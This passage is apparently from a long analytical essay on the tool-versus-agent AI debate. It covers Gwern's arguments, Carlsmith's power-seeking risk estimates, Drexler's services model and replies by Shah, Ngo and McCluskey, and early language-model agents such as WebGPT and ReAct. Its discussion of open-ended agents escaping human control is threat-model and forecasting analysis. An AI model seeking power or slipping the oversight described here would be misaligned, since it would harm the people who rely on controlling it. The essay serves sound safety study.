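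Using the tool costs cT. Using the agent costs rT + (1 − p)(cT + D) on average. The agent is cheaper when

p > (rT + D) / (cT + D).

For example, a tool might cut a one-hour task to 36 minutes (c = 0.6), and a review might take six minutes (r = 0.1).

| Damage from a failure | Example | Success rate at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | A draft summary that nobody has sent | 17% |
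| 1 hour | A change to a program that a colleague must undo | 69% |
| 5 hours | A wrong order to a supplier | 91% |
| 50 hours | A large payment to the wrong account | 99% |

An agent that fails four times in five is worth using for the draft summary, but one that fails once in twenty is too unreliable to make the payment. So "considerably worse" has no single meaning, because how reliable an agent must be depends on how much harm its mistakes do.

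The time spent checking matters as much as the damage. If the review takes 30 minutes instead of six, the threshold for the harmless task rises from 17 percent to 83 percent. If reviewing takes as long as doing the work with the tool, no agent is good enough. This suggests agents would arrive early where a computer can do part of the checking, as when a programmer runs automatic tests on new code. Programmers can also restore the previous version in seconds, which keeps D low. Software should therefore come well before payments, medicine or law. The early pattern fits this prediction, since software development accounted for 90 percent of downloads in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 tools for AI agents. This is weak evidence, however, because the people who build and download such tools are mostly programmers.

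Better tools also raise the success rate an agent needs before people switch to it, which Gwern's comparison leaves out by treating tools as fixed. If an improved chatbot cuts the hour of work to 18 minutes instead of 36, the required rate rises from 69 percent to 85 percent in the case with one hour of damage. A language model that gets better at answering questions makes both the tool and the agent more useful, and people switch only if the agent gains more.

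Whether to stop reviewing the agent's work is a separate calculation. Suppose a failure that nobody catches loses E more hours than one a reviewer catches. Skipping the review saves rT hours every time and loses an extra E hours in a fraction 1 − p of cases, so it saves time on average only when p exceeds 1 − rT/E. With a six-minute review, that threshold is 90 percent when E is one hour and 98 percent when E is five. In this example people would start using the agent when p reaches 69 percent and stop checking its work at 90 percent or higher, depending on E. Spread and delegation would then rise at different times even if everyone acted on a correct estimate of p.

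Gwern's worry about systems failing together also applies here. When a thousand firms use copies of one agent, a single fault can hit all of them at once and may do far more damage than a thousand separate failures. The threshold would then rise as agents spread.

The model ranks tasks by how good an agent must be before people prefer it, but it cannot predict when agents will get that good. The same formula would have predicted rapid change in 2021 if success rates on most office work had reached 95 percent that year, and almost no change by 2040 if they had stayed at 10 percent. Gwern's economic argument takes competence as given, so getting a date from it requires a separate forecast of competence.

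### Why agents might also be cleverer

Gwern thought his other argument was more important. He claimed that even people who want only answers will get better ones from an agent, and he called the proof trivial. An agent can choose only to communicate, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. It can therefore match the tool where other actions are useless and do better where they help, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

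He attached two conditions, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to benefit from its experiments. Both take time to meet, so real agents could be worse than real tools for a long period. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it is weak evidence about the first ones anyone builds.

The practical part of the argument is that learning goes faster when the learner chooses what to learn from. Gwern cites results on active learning, in which a program picks which examples get labelled. For example, a program might have to find a hidden cut-off on a line from 0 to 1, where points below the cut-off are labelled "no" and points above it "yes". If the program receives labelled points at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to locate the cut-off to within a distance ε. If it can choose the points, it can start in the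 middle and halve the remaining interval each time, which takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. To locate the cut-off to within 0.001, it needs about a thousand labels with random points and about ten with chosen ones.

Gwern found the same advantage at several levels of a neural network. Within a single calculation, the network can choose which parts of the input to focus on (a method called attention) and how long to keep computing. During training, a program can choose which examples to train on and how large each adjustment to the network should be. Before training, other software can search for the best network design. Once the system is running, it can experiment on the world. He expected a network with all these kinds of choice to beat one with none.

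His clearest example of the last kind is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the next move in a collection of human games, which made it a tool in Gwern's sense. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human game contained, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. The tool came first because it was an easy way to give the agent a decent start, and the agent surpassed it within the same project. This suggests a short lag, but Go has exact rules and a computer can play millions of games overnight, while a system learning to run a clinic has no such simulator.

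Several of Gwern's "actions" do not make a system an agent in Karnofsky's sense. A translation program that uses attention still gives its output to a person, who decides how to use it. GPT-3 used attention throughout and remained a tool. Much of what the intelligence argument predicts had therefore already happened inside tools by 2020, without any move towards letting them act. Only the experiments on the world require a system to act outside the computer, and even there a software company can collect data from millions of users, retrain the system overnight and test each version before release, while the system makes few decisions. A little freedom to act may also capture most of the benefit. Gwern mentions that customers who compare two randomly chosen queues and join the shorter one wait much less on average than those who pick one at random, but that comparing a third queue reduces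 the wait only a little more.

He also wrote that agents are harder to build, can require much more computation to train, and sometimes need more data. He called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He expected the agent's advantage to appear in the long run and to grow as computers and data sets got bigger. For language models, this suggests first training a large model to predict text, then using rewards to teach it to act. It also suggests that agents would improve slowly at first and then much faster than tools, whereas in the economic argument the pressure toward agents exists from the first day.

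A footnote contains one more clue about competence. A program that has only imitated human examples does badly once it strays into situations the examples never covered, and its losses grow with the square of the time it runs. For example, if it makes a mistake at 1 percent of its steps and every step after the first mistake is wasted, it wastes about half a step on average over 10 steps and about two over 20, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the waste. A language model trained only to predict text would face the same trouble in a loop, so the argument suggests that the first language-model agents would manage short tasks and fail at long ones until developers trained them on the results of their actions.

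The essay contains one dated forecast, which Gwern quotes from François Chollet, a researcher at Google. In January 2019 Chollet suspected that automated search would entirely replace the hand-made tricks of neural network design in less than ten years, or before 2029. The forecast is about how researchers build AI, not whether customers let it act. The intelligence argument also covers the work of AI researchers, who could gain from agents long before anyone else does.

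### Agency by default, and Carlsmith's probabilities

Gwern returned to the subject in November 2021, when a LessWrong reader asked how Karnofsky's May 2012 objections had held up. Developers had been using GPT-3 for 17 months by then, and ChatGPT was still a year away. Gwern answered that his rebuttal basically stood, but he shifted the emphasis. He now thought the line between tool and agent was "very slippery and unprincipled". Agency seemed to him to be the default in any system with interesting abilities, arising without deliberate engineering and hard to prevent.

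Gwern had GPT-3 in mind. It had learned only by predicting text, but people wrote much of that text while pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well can also produce a plan or play the part of someone carrying one out. In the 2016 argument, a system trained on fixed data is an inferior tool, and agents come from a different kind of training. In the 2021 argument, the predictor already has the basic abilities of an agent and someone only has to connect it to something, which should happen very soon after the model is available. Gwern defended the forecast in those terms in 2023. But imitating an agent in text is still far from succeeding at a task, and his 2021 comment doesn't estimate how far.

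Carlsmith (2021) was one of the few people in this debate to give probabilities. He wrote his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in April 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

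According to the EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80 percent chance that, if they were, there would be strong incentives to build and use them. Together these give a 52 percent chance of both. The 20 percent chance he left that incentives would be weaker tempers Gwern's argument, because Carlsmith took the danger seriously and still thought tools and people might do well enough without agents of this kind.

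These numbers are of little use for judging 2022 to 2026. If the yearly chance were constant, the 65 percent would come to about 2 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over those five years. But Carlsmith did not assume a constant chance, and the systems he describes are far more capable than an agent that books a flight or fixes a program. Weaker agents could become common decades before those systems arrive, or never lead to them. In his chapter on incentives, he separates three reasons for building agents that other writers tended to treat as one: agents are useful, the available training methods may produce them most easily, and agency may come as a by-product of sophistication. Gwern's economic argument uses the first, Karnofsky's change of mind in 2016 relied on the second, and Gwern's 2021 comment is a strong version of the third.

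### The pace the two arguments implied for 2022 to 2026

| Measure | Economic argument | Intelligence argument |
|---|---|---|
| First connection | Short lag, because some people will always try (suggested) | Silent in 2016; almost no lag on the 2021 view (suggested) |
| Competence | Silent, since the argument takes it as given | Weak on long tasks at first, then faster gains once developers train on results (suggested) |
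| Delegation | Approval ends first where mistakes are cheap and review is slow or costly (suggested); no year (silent) | Silent |
| Spread | People prefer agents once they are not considerably worse, unless law or fear of disaster intervenes (entailed); no year (silent) | Agents eventually give better answers than tools do (entailed); no year (silent) |
| Scope | Tasks widen as each remaining human step becomes the slowest (suggested) | Silent |

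The entry on spread is the best supported in the economic column because it restates Gwern's conclusion, including the exceptions. The entry on scope is an inference from Amdahl's law. Once nobody has to approve each step, the person writing the next instruction becomes the slowest part of the job, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to give broader instructions. Gwern's examples range from a limited task, such as finding an old photograph, to a machine that makes money indefinitely.

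For the years after ChatGPT, the economic argument fits a staggered change. Agents would take over software tasks and other work where mistakes do little harm as soon as they passed a modest success rate. They would reach regulated work, and work where mistakes do serious harm, much later. One participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought in 2023 that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were making AI systems into agents "as fast as possible". That is evidence for the pressure Gwern described, but his argument does not include an estimate of how quickly it would produce agents.

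The economic argument would be weaker if agents clearly passed the break-even rate for some kind of work, no law prevented their use, and firms still left them unused for years. The intelligence argument would be in doubt if developers spent heavily on training models to act and models trained only on fixed data still matched them, even at answering questions.

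## Drexler's services model and the replies of Shah and Ngo

Gwern expected competition to turn tools into agents. Drexler agreed that people would want machines that act, but thought they would mostly want ones with limited jobs. In his 2019 report, he described how AI could come to do any intellectual task without anyone building a single machine that pursues broad goals of its own. He called agents one class of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves". Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who both replied in January 2019, accepted much of his account of the early years but expected a different outcome.

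### General ability without a general agent

Drexler began by describing how researchers already made AI systems. A team picks a task, collects data, trains a system, releases it and starts on the next version. The system provides a service to a client, which can be a person or another program. In a voice assistant, for example, one component turns speech into words and passes them to another, which works out what the speaker wants.

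Drexler argued that separate services could cover even tasks that nobody foresaw, because developing a new service is itself a service. If a hospital wanted software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, development services would ask the staff what they need, propose a design, and then build, test, monitor and upgrade the software. A collection of services that could do this for any request would be as general as artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though no single service could do everything. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler said that the C in "comprehensive AI services" has the same role as the G in AGI.

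He also separated learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems. The two abilities go together in humans, but software developers usually train a system first and then release a fixed version. A highly competent system therefore need not keep changing itself or form plans that outlast the job. Drexler's favourite example was a translation system that uses deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human psychology to translate books, but still takes in one text, produces another and stops.

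### What makes the services improve faster

Drexler argued that anyone who takes advanced AI seriously should expect it to speed up its own development. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research. Better AI then produces better research tools, which produce better AI, without any one machine having to rewrite itself.

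Drexler could point to programs that researchers had written by 2017 to search for good network designs, training rules and training settings. In the talk he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one labour-intensive part of the work would need human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which a program beat people at choosing training settings. Humans still had to define what such programs searched through, and Drexler expected new ideas to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

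Drexler did not estimate how fast the loop would run, and wrote that his model assumes no particular pace or order for automating research tasks. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how research would speed up as more of it was automated, though the calculation is not Drexler's. If people do research tasks one after another, and automation cuts the time for a fraction *a* of the work to almost nothing, research runs about 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

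| Share of research work automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1× |
| 25% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies it by ten. Early acceleration could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Drexler thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas, which would be true wherever testing was the slow part. His model is compatible with almost any rate of progress between 2022 and 2026, because he didn't forecast one.

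People can supervise AI without slowing this loop down. Drexler distinguished basic research, such as finding a better training method, from applications that affect the world. Basic research can run with little human guidance because its results don't affect the world until someone applies them. Applications need a lot of guidance, but he regarded this as part of making a useful product. Among the five measures of pace, competence could therefore rise quickly while delegation follows more slowly.

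### Bounded services can still act

Drexler wrote that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, though he is commonly misread as expecting AI to take no actions. In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander described services that "would just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs", which fits the translator but not the whole model. When a listener at the talk asked at what point services become agents, Drexler replied that many services already were agents, starting with autonomous cars. He was inclined to call any system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed towards goals. "Agents are great," he said a little later, and added that the question was what kind and for what scope.

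Drexler forecasts that AI will act in bounded tasks, and that nobody will need an open-ended agent to get general ability. An assistant that books a flight and then stops fits the forecast well, and so does one that spends a week fixing a program, if somebody set the task and the limits.

Alexander also wrote that automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project". Drexler, by contrast, treated complete automation as the natural end of a trend already under way. A reader who relied on Alexander's review would therefore expect steady improvement from 2022, while a reader of Drexler's report would expect improvement to speed up.

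Drexler also argued that bounded agents should improve quickly because copies can pool their experience. His example was Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and learning from all of them. If N agents do similar work, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and the training cost per agent falls to 1/N. Each agent also needs less supervision. Suppose an office agent will meet 50,000 kinds of situation in which it has to ask a person for advice, and each answer takes ten minutes. An agent learning alone would need more than 8,000 hours of human help. If 10,000 copies shared every answer, each would need about 50 minutes. Wider use would therefore make agents more competent and less of a burden, which would encourage still wider use.

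Drexler's services model does not depend on a particular training method. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that reinforcement learning would make agents easier to build than tools, and Drexler agreed that it often produces agents. He also accepted that developers might have to let systems explore simulated worlds, driven by something like curiosity, to give them human-like skills. But he argued that open-ended training does not give a system open-ended goals. For example, someone could train an agent by letting it roam through thousands of simulated kitchens and then use it only to load dishwashers.

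### Why open-ended agents would come late

Drexler's criticism focused on what he called an AGI agent, a system that improves itself, can do almost anything and pursues goals in the wider world. He expected such agents to "follow rather than lead" the use of very capable AI, because of the difficulty of building them and the limited demand for them.

General agents are harder to build than services, because a developer must fit every ability, including the ability to do AI research, inside one autonomous system. Drexler noted that most people thought this would take conceptual breakthroughs, while services could grow out of existing methods. If a laboratory did find a way to make AI that is very good at designing AI, it could seal this ability inside a self-improving machine, but using the ability in its existing research would be easier. By the time anyone could build a general agent, the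 same technology would already have produced many services.

Drexler expected weak demand for machines with goals of their own because AI services could do the same work. Companies, armies and governments want cars driven, spacecraft designed and patients cared for, he wrote, and none of this requires such a machine. But he thought people had dreamed of AGI for so long that someone would probably build it out of scientific curiosity "unless actively prevented". He also considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that people would build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money.

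Better AI services make open-ended agents easier to build but also reduce the reasons to build them. The length of the gap between services and agents depends on which effect is stronger, and Drexler did not estimate the size of either. He also presented the model as both a description of AI development and a recommendation for it. If developers had rushed to build open-ended agents in 2023, his forecast would have been wrong, but his advice might still have been good.

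Drexler answered Gwern's point about economic pressure by separating tactics from strategy. He expected people to hand tactical control to AI despite the risks, because fast reactions are so valuable in markets and on battlefields. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and give people more time to evaluate advice before taking it. In the talk he imagined a commander who asks for several plans, with different trade-offs between damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then chooses one. He thought people in such positions would not want to give up their power.

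This argument is convincing for generals and chief executives, but most decisions in an organisation are neither tactical nor strategic. Approving a supplier, answering a complaint and deciding which bug to fix first can all wait an hour, unlike a trade, and nobody's authority depends on doing them personally. Much of the office work that people might give to a language model is of this kind, and Drexler's distinction does not settle how quickly they would hand it over.

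### Shah's reply: integrated systems overtake services

In his summary of the report, Shah disagreed with it about what would happen after the services arrived. He thought services would come first because structured systems are usually available sooner and need less computing power, but he expected a single, monolithic AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

He based this on the recent history of machine learning. Engineers used to build a speech recognition system, for example, as a chain of separate components for sounds, words and grammar. An end-to-end system is one network that learns to go straight from the recording to the text. The chain works better when data and computing power are scarce, because people have already worked out how to divide the problem. With plenty of both, the single network can find a better division than any engineer would.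 Shah had seen this happen in computer vision and language processing, and thought it was happening in robotics.

On this view, the length of the services stage depends on how quickly computing power, data and model size grow, and has little to do with human caution, which determined the pace in Karnofsky's argument. Shah gave no date. His claim resembles Gwern's argument that agents will be smarter than tools, but Gwern based that on the freedom to choose actions, while Shah based his on training all the parts together.

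Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted extracts under the summary. Drexler thought integrated agents looked simpler and more efficient because the people who imagined them had hidden the machinery in an opaque box. He argued that end-to-end training works well when there is one path from input to output, but that a broad range of abilities involves many paths. He expected few useful links between, say, organic chemistry and ancient Greek. At the talk he had asked what reward a developer would use to train one system in both subjects and in controlling a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would call that a single task.

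Shah conceded that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But he maintained that an integrated system would eventually do better on any particular task, and he suspected that knowledge looks so neatly divided partly because human brains are limited. Neither Shah nor Drexler ran an experiment. The evidence from vision and language supports Shah on individual tasks, but Drexler's objection is about one system having to do all of them.

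Shah also noticed that they had been arguing about two separate questions: whether AI systems would be modular or integrated, and whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler about the first but thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems to stay specialised for bounded tasks. The distinction is especially useful for language models. A single network that translates, drafts contracts and writes programs, one request at a time, is evidence against Drexler's picture of many specialised systems but not against his forecast about bounded tasks.

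### How long the gap could last

Wei Dai, a forum participant, asked Shah why anyone would wait to build an open-ended agent. Drexler hoped that people would have time to use advanced services to prepare defences before such agents appeared. Dai thought the services and the agents would arrive almost together. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them and give both access to the internet, and he saw no reason why connecting them should be difficult. The system he described is essentially Tallinn's master program from 2011, with a planning service in place of the predictor.

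Shah offered a tentative reason for a delay. The methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them to build a system that plans very far ahead. Machine learning also seemed very good at learning tasks from examples and very bad at explicit reasoning, so long-term planning might be among the last services to arrive. He admitted that he did not fully know why he had this intuition. He agreed with Dai that the length of the delay was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

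He also thought Drexler would not have called Dai's combination an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal, and its aims would depend on what the user asked the planner to do. The expected gap therefore depends on what counts as an open-ended agent. If any system told to pursue a broad goal counts, the gap could close as soon as a good planner exists. It could be much longer if the term covers only systems trained as a whole to pursue such a goal.

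### Ngo's reply: a dilemma about strong and weak services

Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He thought deep learning might keep succeeding wherever training data was plentiful without ever producing systems that could reason in general. For example, a system trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. If the same happened in most professions, society could change enormously before open-ended agents arrived.

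Ngo objected that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A company might give all its purchasing to one service, which would have to understand suppliers, prices and negotiation, and could do a lot of harm. If it instead used forty small services that each handle one kind of form, something would have to coordinate them. Ngo thought a good coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans. Such a coordinator would look much like the agent Drexler hoped to do without.

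Drexler could reply, as Ngo guessed he would, that the coordinator would also consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well complex work divides into parts. Ngo's example was his own post. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing it, and that impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post. He also pointed out that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so developers might find it more efficient to build one system that has all of them.

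Ngo concluded that the first strongly superhuman AGI would most likely be an open-ended agent. One reason was that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are individuals with open-ended goals. Another was that many researchers expected to reach AGI by training agents in simulated worlds. The human example is weak evidence about what engineers will build, because evolution selected animals for survival and companies select software for sales. Ngo's point about coordination is stronger because it applies even if AI developers aren't trying to copy people.

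Ngo expected pressure to replace humans even if Drexler was right about services. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, a company has no reason to keep them. The owners might then combine the services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

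Shah disagreed with Ngo about how far this would go. He expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, much as he followed Google Maps directions but checked that they did not lead down a closed road. He thought checking would take little time because the AI would do most of the thinking. Ngo replied that an AI working this way would be acting on its own while a human held a finger over a stop button. He compared the AI to a chief executive and the humans to its board of directors. The two were describing nearly the same arrangement, which would be a large increase in delegation from 2019.

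In the same exchange, Ngo described a scenario in which companies apply machine learning to every industry, but the services never become fully general and separate research on agents overtakes them. He thought automation would mostly need more data and engineering, while AGI would need new algorithms. If so, a smooth trend in services is little help in predicting when open-ended agents will appear, because that depends on discoveries outside the trend.

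### Whether developers would want broad goals

Drexler's forecast depends on developers having little reason to give their systems broad goals. Of his readers, Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, examined this assumption most closely. In a comment under Shah's summary, he concluded that Drexler wanted senior decision makers to restrict access to the most powerful planning services. This would work only if fairly responsible organisations developed advanced services well before anyone else had an equally powerful AI. McCluskey found that plausible, but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

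McCluskey's longer discussion in 2019 compared AI with nanotechnology, the field for which Drexler first became known. Drexler had come to recommend factories made of tiny machines over machines that copy themselves, and McCluskey thought most developers would clearly prefer the factories because they were safer and had few disadvantages. He thought the choice was less clear with AI. If people wanted a cure for cancer, under Drexler's approach they would divide the problem into narrower tasks that they could check. McCluskey guessed that this would delay the cure by anything from hours to months, which most people would accept. He expected a large company to be cautious enough to wait, but worried more about a poorly funded start-up.

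McCluskey also proposed a test of whether AI would be modular. If Drexler was right, the main driving software of a self-driving car should combine more than ten machine-learning modules that engineers had trained independently, and if he was wrong it should have fewer than ten. McCluskey searched briefly but found no clear answer. The test addresses Shah's question about integration, but it wouldn't show whether anyone was giving AI broad goals, since even a car run by a single network has the narrow goal of reaching its destination.

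McCluskey returned to the subject in 2022 with the example of a pizza company. An owner with a few hundred employees can dictate the recipe and make every important decision. An owner with thousands has to delegate, and wants people who can balance taste against health without instructions. An investor who owns shares in many companies gives up more control and mostly rewards profit. At each stage, detailed supervision takes more effort than it is worth. McCluskey thought the effort of supervising AI systems would likewise tempt people to give them broader goals, though the comparison weakly suggested that people would put off the riskiest steps until the systems were superhuman.

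McCluskey expected human-level services to exist anywhere from months to a decade before human-level AGI had broad goals, assuming that the leading developers were fairly responsible. If such services had arrived in 2025, broadly agentic AGI would follow between 2025 and 2035. That range is too wide to test his forecast well, but it is more specific than anything in Drexler's report or in the replies of Shah and Ngo. McCluskey had also been drawn to a forum reader's suggestion that intelligence is the hard part and that agency is more like writing a good prompt. If that is right, the gap between services and broadly agentic AGI lasts only as long as people choose not to prompt the systems to pursue broad goals.

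Alexander had a similar doubt in 2019. He described an AI that reads about past ways of making paperclips and suggests plans to a human, who then makes paperclips 10 percent more effectively. He thought an open-ended agent would do far better, so he expected pressure to build one eventually, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler would answer that the agent should be compared with a large collection of services, many of which take actions, and not with a single service that gives advice, as in Alexander's example.

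### The pace the three positions implied for 2022 to 2026

| Measure | Drexler | Shah | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First connection | Short lag, since developers adopt new abilities eagerly (suggested) | Silent | Silent |
| Competence | Bounded agents improve faster as AI automates research (entailed); rate (silent) | Structured systems lead first, then integrated ones win task by task (entailed); dates (silent) | Strong where training data is plentiful, weak at general reasoning (suggested) |
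| Delegation | Tactical control passes to AI while people keep strategic decisions (entailed); everything in between (silent) | People keep checking important decisions but do little of the work (suggested) | People lose their role once they add nothing (entailed); year (silent) |
| Spread | Services of all kinds spread, with agents among them (entailed); share that are agents (silent) | Silent | Services replace people in most difficult jobs before AGI arrives (suggested) |
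| Scope | Bounded tasks first (entailed); open-ended agents late, though likely in the end (suggested) | Bounded tasks first, and integrated systems may stay bounded (suggested) | Bounded services first, then an open-ended agent as the first strongly superhuman system (suggested) |

Drexler's entry on first connection comes from his talk, where he said that developers would "pounce on" advances in learning methods and build them into more and more services. His entries on competence and scope are consistent with agents that appear soon after capable language models, take on longer tasks each year at an increasing rate, and still work on jobs that a person has defined. The early arrival of many bounded agents would therefore not contradict his model. The model would be wrong if AI progress had come to depend on one open-ended, self-improving agent, or if companies had found that they needed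 such agents to get general ability.

Drexler, Shah and Ngo all expected bounded services to come first, so the first years of the period can't show which of them was right. They would disagree about what would happen if someone gave a broad job, such as running a research programme for a year, to a collection of bounded services and agents under human managers, and gave the same job whole to a single integrated system. Drexler would expect the collection to do at least as well, however much computing power both sides had. Shah would expect the single system to do better once it had enough computing power and data, but would not be surprised if it then stopped and waited for its next assignment. Ngo would also expect the single system to do better if it was strongly superhuman, and would expect it to be pursuing an open-ended goal.

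## How soon language models were connected to tools

Tallinn and Wei Dai both thought it would be easy to connect a capable planner to something that carries out its plans. Karnofsky at first called this neither easy nor tempting. GPT-3 was the first broadly capable model that outsiders could try connecting to tools, and by mid-2023 hobbyists, academics and OpenAI had all connected language models to them. Their attempts are good evidence of how soon people made the connection, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone got useful work out of it.

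### GPT-3 at the command line

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 interface on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, so developers had to apply for access. OpenAI (2020) described it as "text in, text out". A developer could "program" it by showing it a few examples of the desired result.

One early program used GPT-3 to operate a computer's command line. The GitHub user RA80533 saved a copy of the code as *OpenAI natural language shell example*. Apart from the prompt, the code is about a dozen lines long. The prompt pairs six requests in English with the matching commands, such as "List files" with `ls -l`. The user types a new request, GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a command, and the program asks the user whether to run it. The program never passes the result back to GPT-3, so the model cannot choose a next step based on it.

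The copy is undated, but Towards Data Science's *The Way you Write Code Is About to Change*, an article about the interface published on 18 June 2020, opens with two of the same commands. The example was therefore probably circulating within a week of the launch, and the example's title suggests that OpenAI wrote it.

In a 2023 comment under the LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology*, Gwern thought it had taken "all of a few weeks" for someone to connect GPT-3's interface to a command line in June 2020 and try to make it autonomous. Evidence from 2020 supports the part about the command line, but the attempt at autonomy is harder to confirm. *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up of the first month in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, lists programs that wrote web pages, legal language and song lyrics, and mentions turning English into terminal commands, but it describes no program that chose its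 own next step. The nearest was an app that answered emails in the voice of a famous person, apparently without anyone checking the replies. A list of the most impressive demos would leave out a failed experiment, so somebody may well have tried what Gwern described.

OpenAI also limited what developers could release. Its reviewers asked how open-ended each application was before it could go live, and by September 2020 its guidance listed keeping a human in the loop as one way to make an application safer. OpenAI was mainly worried about misuse such as spam, but a company that wanted to sell an unsupervised agent would have had to pass the same review.

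### Code, browsers and robots

OpenAI released an interface to Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, on 10 August 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code* (2021). In its announcement, OpenAI wrote of GPT-3 that "the only way it affects the world is through the mind of the reader", while Codex could turn an English request into instructions for other software. Anyone who ran the shell example had already given GPT-3 another way to affect the world, but OpenAI was now advertising this ability as a feature, a year after it had been a demonstration.

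OpenAI's *WebGPT* (December 2021) gave a language model a text-based web browser. Given a question, the model moved from page to page and wrote an answer. OpenAI trained it on contractors' demonstrations and their comparisons of results. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both worked on AI safety, had suggested the project. Their role fits poorly with Karnofsky's expectation that shortsighted greed would lead people to connect models to tools early.

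WebGPT chose its own next step, so it meets the definition of a language-model agent. Karnofsky might still have called it a tool, since it only collected data and produced an answer for a person to read.

In 2022 a Google team built SayCan, a system in which a language model proposed actions for a robot and a second model ranked them by what the robot could do in its surroundings. That September the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that worked inside a web browser. The user typed a request, and the model clicked, scrolled and filled in forms while the user watched. Adept did not release it to the public at the time.

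### Reason, act, observe, repeat

WebGPT needed expensive human feedback. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, published in October, got a language model to act with no further training at all. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and put between one and six worked examples in its prompt. Suppose the question is whether the Brooklyn Bridge or London's Tower Bridge opened first:

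1. *Reason.* The model writes a sentence noting that it needs both opening dates.
2. *Act.* It writes `search[Brooklyn Bridge]`.
3. *Observe.* The surrounding program runs the search and adds the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article to the text. If the date isn't there, the model can write `lookup[opened]` to get the next sentence that contains the word.
4. *Repeat.* The model notes the year 1883, searches for Tower Bridge, finds 1894 and writes `finish[Brooklyn Bridge]`.

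The text so far is called the context. At step t it contains every earlier observation o and action a:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The model acts as a policy π(a_t | c_t), a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the context c_t. In earlier systems the model could choose only from a set A of actions such as searching. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set to A ∪ L, where L is everything that can be written in language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it stays in the context and so affects what the model does next.

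Simplified, the program around the model looks like this:

```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to 7 times:
    step = model(context)         # a thought and an action
    if the action is finish: report the answer and stop
    result = run(action)          # search or lookup
    context = context + step + result
```

These six lines are close to the master program Tallinn imagined in 2011. The rest is the model, which already existed, and the search and lookup commands. The seven-step limit is the one the team used for questions of this kind, because more steps did not help.

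The loop is trivial to write, but getting good results from it was harder. *ReAct* calls its prompts straightforward to write, since a person only has to type out their own thoughts and actions. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) instead calls implementing the method "not a trivial task" because the prompts require a detailed understanding of the job and the tools. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raised a more serious doubt, finding that in a text game set in a simulated household, the benefit came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. Someone with a new kind of task would have had to write new examples to get good results from the loop.

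The loop could have run on GPT-3 in 2020, and two things help to explain why the method took another 28 months. One is GPT-3's memory, which OpenAI's Codex announcement gave as 4 kilobytes, or about 4,000 characters. If each step adds 600 characters, the context is full after six steps, with no room for worked examples. The other is that researchers did not begin to publish on prompting models to reason step by step until 2022. Yao and colleagues reported better results with a GPT-3 model than with PaLM, but this does not show that the method would have worked well with the original GPT-3, because OpenAI had updated the model since its launch.

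The researchers were also more careful about what they let the model do than the hobbyists who came next. It could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and it shopped on a research copy of a website, where it couldn't spend money.

### Plugins, Auto-GPT and function calling

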